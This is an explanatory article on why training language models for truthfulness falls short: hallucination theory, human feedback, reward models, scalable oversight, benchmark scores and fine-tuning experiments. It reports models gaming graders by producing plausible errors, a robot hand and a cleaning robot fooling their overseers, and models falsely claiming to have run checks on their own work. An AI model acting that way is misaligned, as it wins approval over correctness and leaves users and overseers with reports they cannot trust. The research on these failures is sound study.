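# Training language models to be truthful: the limits of human feedback and reinforcement learning, and why reviewers miss plausible errors

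## What it means to train a model to be truthful

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to assign probabilities to words, and it writes by choosing likely words one after another. The resulting sentences can be false, and chatbots built on such models have invented birthdays, book titles and court cases. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. To reduce such errors, developers train the model further by showing it good answers, having people compare its answers, and rewarding answers that pass a check. These methods depend on someone or something telling true answers from false ones, and people often accept wrong answers that look right.

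### Truthful, honest and calibrated

A truthful model avoids stating falsehoods, even ones it represents internally as true, while an honest model states only what it represents internally as true. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as truthful if, for every statement S, it states S only if S is true, and as honest if it states S only if it believes S.

A model is calibrated if, across many answers, its confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the answers that it gives with 70% confidence, for example, are right. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) takes an illustration from earlier work in statistics, in which a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain.

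If a user asks for the capital of Australia and a model answers "Sydney" with 70% confidence, the answer is not truthful, because the capital is Canberra. The answer is still honest if the model's internal representation also favours Sydney. The model may also be well calibrated, since about three in ten of a well-calibrated model's answers at 70% confidence are wrong. If the model instead represents Canberra as the capital but answers "Sydney" because the user insisted on it, the answer is neither truthful nor honest.

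According to *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), developers often treat truthfulness scores as evidence of honesty, but most truthfulness tests measure only whether a model's beliefs are correct. The paper's own test was built to separate honesty from accuracy. In its evaluation of 30 widely used models, leading ones readily lied under pressure.

Evans and colleagues nonetheless recommend truthfulness as the first target, because a tester can check a statement against the world without settling what it means for a program to believe something. They also warn that if training rewards a falsehood and penalises only dishonesty, a model can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood. Since nobody can build a system that is never wrong, they propose only that a system should avoid statements it could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

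Truthfulness alone is easy to achieve. A model that always abstains, replying "I don't know" to every question, never states a falsehood, and a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. Developers therefore want answers that are informative as well as true.

### Why predicting text produces falsehoods

Training begins with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives higher probability to text that people wrote. Some of that text is wrong. Many people have written that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, so a model that predicts human text well will give that sentence a high probability. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, a test of questions that some people answer wrongly, call a falsehood learned this way an imitative falsehood.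 They contrast it with errors such as the answer of 14,812 that OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 gave for 1,241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). Learning the training text more thoroughly should reduce such arithmetic errors, but it makes the model more likely to repeat the superstition.

Removing false statements from the training text would not be enough to make a model truthful. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A model can't infer a person's birthday from text about other people, as it can infer a word's spelling from patterns in other words.

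Their proof that even error-free text leads to such guesses compares writing with judging. Take a collection of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random falsehoods, and sort it by the model's own probabilities: any statement above a certain threshold counts as valid. The rate of errors in what the model writes then has a lower limit:

writing error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

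Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that the model might plausibly produce, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at the threshold. The two subtracted terms are small, because each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, and because pretraining pushes δ towards zero. For birthdays that the training text never mentions, sorting is little better than chance, so the sorting error is close to one half and the writing error is close to one.

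How often this happens depends on how many facts are rare. Alan Turing's estimator uses the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. Applied to training text, it implies that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. (The exact theorem subtracts δ and some small terms, which for a billion training examples come to about one percentage point.) Country capitals, by contrast, appear many times in the text, and models rarely get them wrong, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later journal version of the argument.

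This result applies to models fresh from pretraining, and it does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be very bad at predicting text. The theory also does not explain every kind of hallucination. Authors, institutions and indexes list a published article many times, so Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make up references. They suggest one possible cause is that the model has too few parameters to store everything in its training data.

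Missing knowledge explains only some of the false answers models give. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that excluded one of them. Asked to name the right one, models from four developers chose wrongly on between 2.5% and 37% of 2,925 questions, depending on the model and its settings. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Hu and colleagues suggest that a frequent association can outweigh the detail that decides the question. A model might pick Einstein over Fermi as the physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, because the training text so often puts Einstein's name next to the theory. If they are right, giving models more facts will still leave some false answers.

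### The steps of training

After pretraining, developers usually use supervised fine-tuning. People write or select good answers to sample questions, and developers train the model to imitate those answers. The model still learns by predicting text, as in pretraining, but from a smaller and better body of text.

Writing a good answer takes skill and time, and recognising one is often easier, so the next step uses comparisons. The model produces two answers to the same question, and a grader, the person or model that judges an output, picks the better one. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores outputs by predicting which ones graders prefer. The reward model replaces the graders in the step after that, which requires more judgements than people could give.

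In the reinforcement learning step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers commonly add a penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from where it started. The whole procedure, from comparisons to reinforcement learning, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method, notes that developers repeat the cycle in practice.

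For some tasks, developers can score answers without human judgement. A program can run code against tests, or compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. Such a program or reference answer is called a checker, and the result of the check can replace the reward model's score. Checkers work where someone can specify in advance what a right answer looks like, which is easier for a sum than for a page of legal advice.

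Kalai and colleagues credit RLHF and related methods with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which models copy from human text. But these methods can also make models less calibrated. On a multiple-choice exam, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala think their theory would predict this trade-off, since a calibrated predictor of text has to guess at one-off facts.

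### Correctness, approval and reward

Judging any of these steps means considering whether an output is correct, whether a human approves it, and what reward it receives in training. These can differ, but they are easy to confuse because they agree for many answers. An invented example shows how they can differ.

Suppose a lawyer asks a model for a federal appeals case on whether an employer must pay workers for the time they spend putting on protective gear. The model cites *Harlan v. Westbrook Foods*, 412 F.3d 887 (9th Cir. 2005), and summarizes the decision in a sentence, but no court ever decided such a case. The citation is correctly formatted, with the names of the parties, the volume and page of the law report, the court and the year. The answer is still incorrect, regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

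Whether an answer is approved depends on who reviews it and for how long. If a grader had a few minutes to choose between a wrong answer with a specific, relevant citation and one that admits the model cannot name a case with certainty, the grader would prefer the one with the citation. That answer is a plausible error, which is a wrong answer that a reviewer with ordinary time and knowledge would probably accept.

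The reward comes from a reward model, which has no access to the law reports. It has learned from thousands of earlier comparisons that answers with precise citations tend to win, so it gives this one a high score and the cautious answer a low one, even though the cautious answer contained nothing false. Reinforcement learning then makes answers like the high-scoring one more probable. If a second, more careful grader searches for the case and rejects the high-scoring answer, its score stays high until developers retrain the reward model on enough rejections of that sort.

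A checker would change the reward, but how much it would help depends on what it checks. The invented case would pass if the checker tested only the format of citations. Looking the case up in a database would catch the invention, but the checker would still pass a real case cited for a ruling that the case does not contain.

The gap between approval and correctness has practical consequences. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research with invented cases that they believed were genuine. During training, the model can raise its score by widening this gap, because the reward model learns from human approval and never from the truth itself. Casper and colleagues class this among the fundamental limits of RLHF, which better execution of the method can ease but not remove. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated robotic hand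 to grasp an object, using feedback from people who saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object instead of towards the object, because the two movements looked the same to the viewers.

### Scalable oversight

This difficulty is an instance of scalable oversight, the problem of how to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which explained it with a robot that cleans offices. The designers want a result that would please the user after a few hours of detailed inspection. No one can inspect every training run for hours, so training relies on quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible. A robot can do well on those signals by hiding the mess under a rug. In this original version of the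 problem, the designers have a sound way to judge the work, but it takes too long to use often.

Later definitions put more weight on the difficulty of evaluation. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. More hours of inspection might not be enough then, because the inspector may lack the knowledge to see what is wrong. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate as obstacles.

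Truthfulness is a case of scalable oversight because developers want each statement to be true, but checking one can take an expert hours or require knowledge no available expert has. Training has to rely on an easier check, whether the answer seems true to a grader, which plausible errors pass.

Evans and colleagues expected the problem to grow as models became more capable, and compared its extreme form to a hunter-gatherer having to evaluate the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. Researchers have since proposed and tested several ways to help graders, including debate between AI systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings, but no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a method in production.

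## Measuring false answers, and how common they are now

Testers usually measure truthfulness by asking a model a fixed set of questions and sorting its replies into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. They can calculate several percentages from those counts, and the choice of percentage can change which model looks more truthful.

### Accuracy, errors and abstentions

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, the error rate is the share it answers wrongly, and the abstention rate is the share it declines to answer. The conditional error rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. It measures how often the model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer when it doesn't give the right answer. A net score is accuracy minus the error rate, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

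The table applies these measures to four invented models, each of which faced 100 questions.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 90% | 20% |
| Error rate | 40% | 5% | 8% | 16% |
| Abstention rate | 0% | 35% | 2% | 64% |
| Conditional error rate | 100% | 12.5% | 80% | 20% |
| Net score | 20 | 55 | 82 | 4 |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but A makes 40 false statements and B makes five. Ranking them by accuracy would hide this difference. It would also encourage guessing, because a model has no chance of being right when it abstains.

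The conditional error rate can mislead as well. Model C's rate is four times Model D's, yet C makes half as many false statements because it answers far more questions correctly. The conditional error rate helps show whether a model recognises the gaps in its knowledge, but estimating how many falsehoods users will read requires the plain error rate.

### TruthfulQA and the effect of size

TruthfulQA, the 2021 test of common misconceptions, has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues tried their draft questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right. That left 437 questions, and they added 380 more without trying them first. GPT-3 gave the false answer that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis.

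The best model in the study, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question was truthful on 94%. Because Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful, they also scored whether each answer was informative. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, against 87% of the person's, so most of the model's truthful answers were uninformative.

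Larger models were generally less truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The way the questions were selected put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but this can't fully explain the trend, which also appeared in model families that weren't used in the selection. Larger models also did better than smaller ones on control questions that had the same form but didn't involve misconceptions. This supports the explanation that larger models had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly.

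Recent models show the opposite trend on other tests. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of long answers with citations, found that hallucination rates fell as models grew. The rate was 85.1% for the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5, 75.9% for the middle version and 71.8% for the standard version. Among Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, it fell from 79.5% for the weakest to 60.0% for the strongest.

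These results are compatible with the 2021 finding. HalluHard contains questions about specialised details, where more knowledge helps, while TruthfulQA contains questions that a model may get wrong because it has learned people's mistakes. The newer models had also gone through much more training after pretraining, which Lin and colleagues had suggested would improve truthfulness more than size alone. Size may also help less when the model should decline to answer. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models did not always do better on such tasks.

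By 2025, leading models scored so highly on TruthfulQA that the benchmark no longer distinguished well between them. Researchers turned to questions about obscure facts, which models get wrong more often because they lack knowledge than because they repeat a popular myth.

### Recalling facts

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, consists of short questions, each with one undisputed answer that should not change over time. A model that can search the web now answers nearly all of these questions correctly. Fan and colleagues cite 95.1% accuracy for GPT-5 with reasoning and search. Scores can't rise much further, because about 3% of the benchmark's items contain errors.

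Recalling facts without search is harder. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the test, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. These figures do not separate the questions each model answered wrongly from those it declined.

AA-Omniscience is a test designed to separate the two. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describe it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The company says that a program built on a language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources. It ranks models by net score and calls the conditional error rate the "hallucination rate", counting partial answers with abstentions.

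*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, has a different leader on each measure. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest conditional error rate, 4%, and Carbon comes second with 11%.

Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly. That leaves only about 10% for partial answers and abstentions, so its conditional error rate is close to 70%. Carbon's net score of 54 and conditional error rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Per 100 questions, Carbon therefore gives about nine fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 and about 17 fewer wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if the harm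 from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one.

Argon also combines a low conditional error rate with a limited share of correct answers. Its net score is outside the top three, so it can have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

Models have improved quickly on this test. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that leading models scored only slightly above zero when the test launched in November 2025, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. In April 2026, the best accuracy Artificial Analysis listed was 57%, for GPT-5.5, and the lowest conditional error rate was 17%, for xAI's Grok 4.20. The later figures of 68% and 4% come from version 1.1, which is harder because it leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models scored lower after the change. Training on leaked questions doesn't seem to explain the gains, because net scores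 on the published and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

### Answers with citations

People also ask for explanations several paragraphs long and then ask follow-up questions. HalluHard imitates these conversations. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a court should admit testimony that the accused had talked of visiting his mother 1,000 miles away. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

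Fan and colleagues built an automatic judge that splits each answer into single claims and searches the web for each cited source, retrieving the full text, including PDFs, when necessary. A claim fails on reference if the source does not exist or the citation is wrong, and it fails on content if the source does not support what the model wrote. Either failure counts as a hallucination. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge instead checks them for packages and functions that do not exist, and fails the whole answer if it finds one.

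Fan and colleagues give an example of a content failure involving SimpleQA. A claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge" cites the real SimpleQA paper, but that paper requires answers that stay the same over time.

Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% across the four fields. GPT-5.2 with reasoning had the lowest rate, 53.8%. With search, the rates fell to 30.2% for Opus 4.5 and 38.2% for GPT-5.2. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures describe the leading systems of late 2025.

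Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines. On research questions, the rate for Opus 4.5 fell from 84.0% to 29.6%. But on legal questions the rate for GPT-5.2 rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and on programming the rate for Opus 4.5 rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

Separating the two kinds of failure on the research questions shows which errors remained after a search:

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures |
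|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the invented or faulty references, but about half the time GPT-5.2 with search still cited a real source that did not support its claim. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from their search results. They also suggest that Opus 4.5 did better partly because it cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. If so, some of the gap between the two models comes from which sources they chose rather than how well they read them.

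The rates also changed over the course of a conversation. In the three fields with citations, models hallucinated more in later replies, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared in a later one. A model receives the whole conversation as input, so it works partly from its own earlier mistakes. In programming the rate fell over the conversation, which Fan and colleagues attribute to requests becoming narrower, such as fixing a single function.

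More reasoning did not always help either. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. Longer reasoning produced longer answers with more references, and so more claims that could be wrong.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked the models 350 short questions, some about real but little-known artworks and papers and others about ones the researchers had made up. The models abstained more often on the invented items and gave more false answers about the real ones. The researchers suspect that the training text contains a few traces of the real items, enough to give a guess some chance of being right.

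### What developers report

Developers also publish results in system cards, which describe their tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The test measured how often the new model made any error in its response and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, especially at settings that allow little time for reasoning. OpenAI expects error rates to be much higher on these conversations than in ordinary use.

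OpenAI built the test from conversations that users had flagged, which also limits the result. Users can flag only the errors they notice, so the test probably contains too few plausible errors. If some of the conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison would favour Astra, because the test would include questions chosen for Sol's failures and none chosen for Astra's.

OpenAI also tested whether models make false statements about their own work, such as claiming to have run a check that they never ran. On programming tasks chosen to provoke such claims, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning setting.

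A model's accuracy can rise even as it gives more false answers. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Measured by accuracy alone, this would have counted as an improvement. Tests of recall also don't count false claims that a model makes knowingly. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than Mythos 5 to make such claims when an operator instructed it to and it judged the harm to be low.

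Two months earlier, Anthropic had found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 stated an answer confidently although it was unsure. Counts of right and wrong answers miss some of these cases, since an overconfident answer may still be correct.

A low error count doesn't show that a model is well calibrated either. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model was wrong on 12.1% of a multilingual test and "unsure" on 55.2%, and describes the model as well calibrated. But declining half of all questions at random would also halve a model's errors, without improving its calibration.

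### Why the rates cannot be compared

GPT-5.2 with reasoning has at least four published hallucination rates. According to Aigazine, a news site that summarised OpenAI's system card for the model, 0.8% of its claims were wrong and 5.8% of its responses contained a major error. On HalluHard, the model's hallucination rate was 38.2% with search and 53.8% without.

Part of the difference comes from whether testers count false claims or responses that contain at least one false claim. If each response contains seven claims, and each claim has an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, about 5.5% of responses will contain at least one error.

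The choice of questions matters more. OpenAI's test of GPT-5.2 used prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while HalluHard focuses on specialised details. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models reach rates of around 1% on LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics, even without search. Testers also make their questions harder as models improve, as Artificial Analysis did, so a rate can stay level between versions of a test while models get better.

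Testers also differ in what they count as an error. On AA-Omniscience, an answer is wrong if it disagrees with the reference answer. On HalluHard, even a true statement counts as a hallucination if the model cites the wrong source for it. HalluHard's rate is the number of hallucinations divided by the number of claims the judge could check, so questions the model declines to answer don't affect it. On AA-Omniscience, abstaining lowers the conditional error rate.

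For these reasons, Argon's 4% on AA-Omniscience and Opus 4.5's 30.2% on HalluHard do not show that Argon is more truthful. Comparisons are more reliable between models run on the same version of the same test under the same settings. None of these tests measures what share of the answers people receive in everyday use are false.

### Errors by automatic graders

Human checking is slow, so testers usually leave the verdicts to another model, which makes mistakes of its own. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that a grader accepts as correct, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. If the true error rate is *e*, the false positive rate *f* and the false alarm rate *a*, the test will report

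measured error rate = *e*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *e*)*a*

As a model improves, the grader's mistakes make up a larger share of its measured error rate. Suppose a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones. A model that is wrong half the time will have a measured error rate of 42.5%, which is too low. A model that is wrong 2% of the time will have a measured rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. If a developer then halves that model's true error rate to 1%, the measured rate falls only to about 5.8%.

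Fan and colleagues compared HalluHard's judge with two postgraduate students, who spent around ten hours checking some 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The judge agreed with the students' joint verdict on 97.0% of references but on only 87.9% of the harder decisions about content, where the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. In the main test, the measured rate of content failures for Opus 4.5 fell from 83.9% without search to 29.5% with it. If the judge erred equally often in that test, and always in the same direction, the true rate with search could be as low as about 17% or as high as about 42%. Such errors are too small to explain the drop, but they could easily reverse the order of two models that are a few points apart.

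How much a grader reads affects which mistakes it makes. SAFE, an earlier automatic grader, works from the short extracts shown in search results. It can reject a true claim because the supporting passage is deep in the document, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous. In the same comparison, it agreed with the students on 81.8% of content decisions.

TruthfulQA's automatic judge matched human verdicts on 90% to 96% of answers from models not included in its training data. That agreement rate will not hold for every later model, because how often a grader accepts false answers depends on the kind of errors they contain. Suppose a model is wrong 30% of the time and the grader never rejects a correct answer. If the grader accepts 10% of the errors, the measured error rate is 27%. If further training makes the errors more plausible and the grader accepts 40% of them, the measured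 error rate falls to 18%, although the model is wrong just as often.

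## Training on example answers

The people who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning and the model being trained each know facts that the other does not. In this debate, a model "knows" a fact if it can produce the fact when prompted. In a 2023 talk at Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that this mismatch in knowledge teaches models to hallucinate even when every example answer is correct. The AI news site The Decoder reported his illustration, a training question that asks for the name of the *Star Wars* spin-off film about Han Solo.

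The film, *Solo*, came out in 2018. Suppose an older model's pretraining text ends before that year, while a newer model's text mentions the film often. If the example answer is "Solo", training on it reinforces the newer model for stating a fact it has stored, but reinforces the older model for producing a film title with nothing to support it. If the writer has never heard of the film and puts "I don't know", the older model learns to say when it lacks a fact, but the newer one learns to withhold a fact it has stored.

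The writer usually cannot find out what either model has stored. Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, pointed out that human demonstrators may know more than the model that imitates them. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explained why the harm would spread beyond a single question. If the older model only memorised "Solo", it would do little damage. But developers want models to generalise from the examples to new questions, and the only general lesson the older model could learn from this one is to answer questions about films with a confident title.

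Some readers of Goldberg's post were not convinced. One argued that if fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters, the model may just learn the new fact, as it does in pretraining. Another pointed to OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, where the versions fine-tuned on examples hallucinated less than the pretrained ones. At the time, Schulman's argument rested mostly on reasoning, and experiments on it followed over the next three years.

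### New facts damage old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues varied how many of the facts in the training examples were new to the model. They used short questions, such as where someone was born or who someone is married to. They tested what Google's pretrained model PaLM 2-S knew by asking it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they took the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, giving 170 answers per question.

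A fact was highly known if the most probable answer was always right, and maybe known if it was right only some of the time. It was weakly known if the most probable answer was never right but at least one random sample was, and unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. The sorting seems to have worked, since even after fine-tuning, the models got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

The researchers then fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions and tested it on other questions. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, leaving out the unknown examples made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 passes, the model could reproduce every training answer, but its test accuracy had fallen,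 with larger drops for training sets that contained more unknown facts.

The effect is easiest to see with training sets drawn from a single category:

| Facts in the training set | Test accuracy at the peak | Test accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
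| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model failed on almost half of the questions that it had reliably answered before. A simple formula fits the results across the mixed training sets well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ size of set) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ size of set)

Learning an unknown fact therefore hurt the model slightly more than learning a known one helped it. The same pattern appeared on kinds of question absent from the training set, although both effects were less than half as large. For example, learning unknown facts about where places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

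Goldberg's reader was right that fine-tuning can add new facts, but the model lost some old ones in the process. The experiment does not fully confirm Schulman's explanation either. The model answered every question, so its accuracy fell because right answers became wrong ones, and the experiment can't show whether the model became more willing to guess. Gekhman and colleagues also tested only one model, on very short answers.

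### What a model does when it lacks the answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested something closer to Schulman's claim. They proposed that a fine-tuned model falls back on one "blind guess" for every question that lies outside its knowledge. The guess is the distribution of answers P that minimises the total training penalty L over the unfamiliar examples:

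P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples *i*

Here sᵢ is the target answer for example *i*. The formula does not depend on what the question is about. In supervised fine-tuning, the blind guess is the mix of answers the writers gave to the unfamiliar examples.

To check this, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions. One training set spread the target answers evenly over A, B, C and D. Another kept that even spread for familiar questions but split the targets for unfamiliar ones evenly between B and C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread over all four letters and the second model's towards an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was.

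They then used trivia questions to test whether a model could learn to abstain in the same way. A model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When the researchers changed the target to "I don't know" for unfamiliar training questions, the model abstained on unfamiliar test questions instead. A third model was trained on as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned regardless of how familiar the questions were, and it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

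This is good evidence for Schulman's view that confident examples teach confident guessing. The fallback also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model guessed or abstained depending on which earned more reward on average. Kang and colleagues point out, though, that their account describes questions a model knows nothing about, while many real questions are partly familiar.

### Interference between similar facts

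The loss of old facts may have a different cause. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the earlier experiment with small open models, training them on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The main test model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, reached a peak of 93% accuracy on other facts it already knew, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown ones. When the training set contained no unknown facts, accuracy stayed high and ended at 96%.

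To find the cause, the researchers invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some names combined parts of real city names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If fine-tuning did damage by teaching the model to answer without knowledge, both sets should have been equally harmful, because the model knew nothing about either. If the model was running out of storage, the damage should have depended on the number of new facts.

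The results fit neither explanation well. The model's accuracy on facts it had known fell by 39 percentage points after it learned a million facts about places with city-like names, but by at most four points after it learned facts about places with random identifiers, even a million of them. The model learned both sets completely. With 10,000 facts, the drop grew as the names became more like those of real cities, from 2.1 points for random identifiers to 3.8 and 7.2 for intermediate names and 10.3 for fully city-like names.

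Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that links each subject to an answer. Each subject has a vector k, its key, and each answer has a vector u. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of a candidate country *y* for Milan changes by approximately

change in score = η⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

The learning rate η sets the size of each training step, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions, and the brackets measure how much two vectors point in the same direction. Bergadena's key is close to Milan's, so the score of "Greece" rises for Milan too. After enough of these increases, "Greece" can overtake "Italy". Training on a place with a random identifier pushes just as strongly towards "Greece", but the score for Milan barely changes because the two keys hardly overlap.

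The theory predicts which facts are most at risk, but not exactly how many the model will lose. Some leakage may also extend beyond similar subjects. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, a 2025 follow-up, cites earlier work in which the words of a newly learned answer became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, so their results don't apply to the older model in the *Solo* example, which never had the answer. Interference can explain why models lose facts they had. How they respond to questions they could never answer is explained by Kang's blind guess.

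If interference causes the loss, a developer can try to limit it directly. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the format of the task, and kept a frozen copy. They then trained on all the facts with a second term in the penalty:

total penalty = prediction error + λ × difference from the frozen copy's output probabilities

The weight λ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the copy. This method, called self-distillation, reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without it. Penalising changes to the parameters worked much less well. A developer who doesn't need the model to learn new facts can train only the attention layers, which combine information from different words. Trained this way, the model learned the format but only about 1% of the unknown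 facts, and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones.

The researchers also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Accuracy on held-out facts rose from 82% in the pretrained model to 87% at the highest point of any run. By the end of training, it was 79.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. An automatic judge preferred the self-distilled model's answers slightly more often than the ordinary model's, and the attention-only model's slightly less often.

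These results also suggest an answer to the objection about InstructGPT. Fine-tuning can help a model recall facts it has already learned, but also make it lose facts later in training. A fine-tuned model may therefore hallucinate less than the pretrained one, but still more than necessary. However, the Alpaca test used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

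### Copying a stronger model

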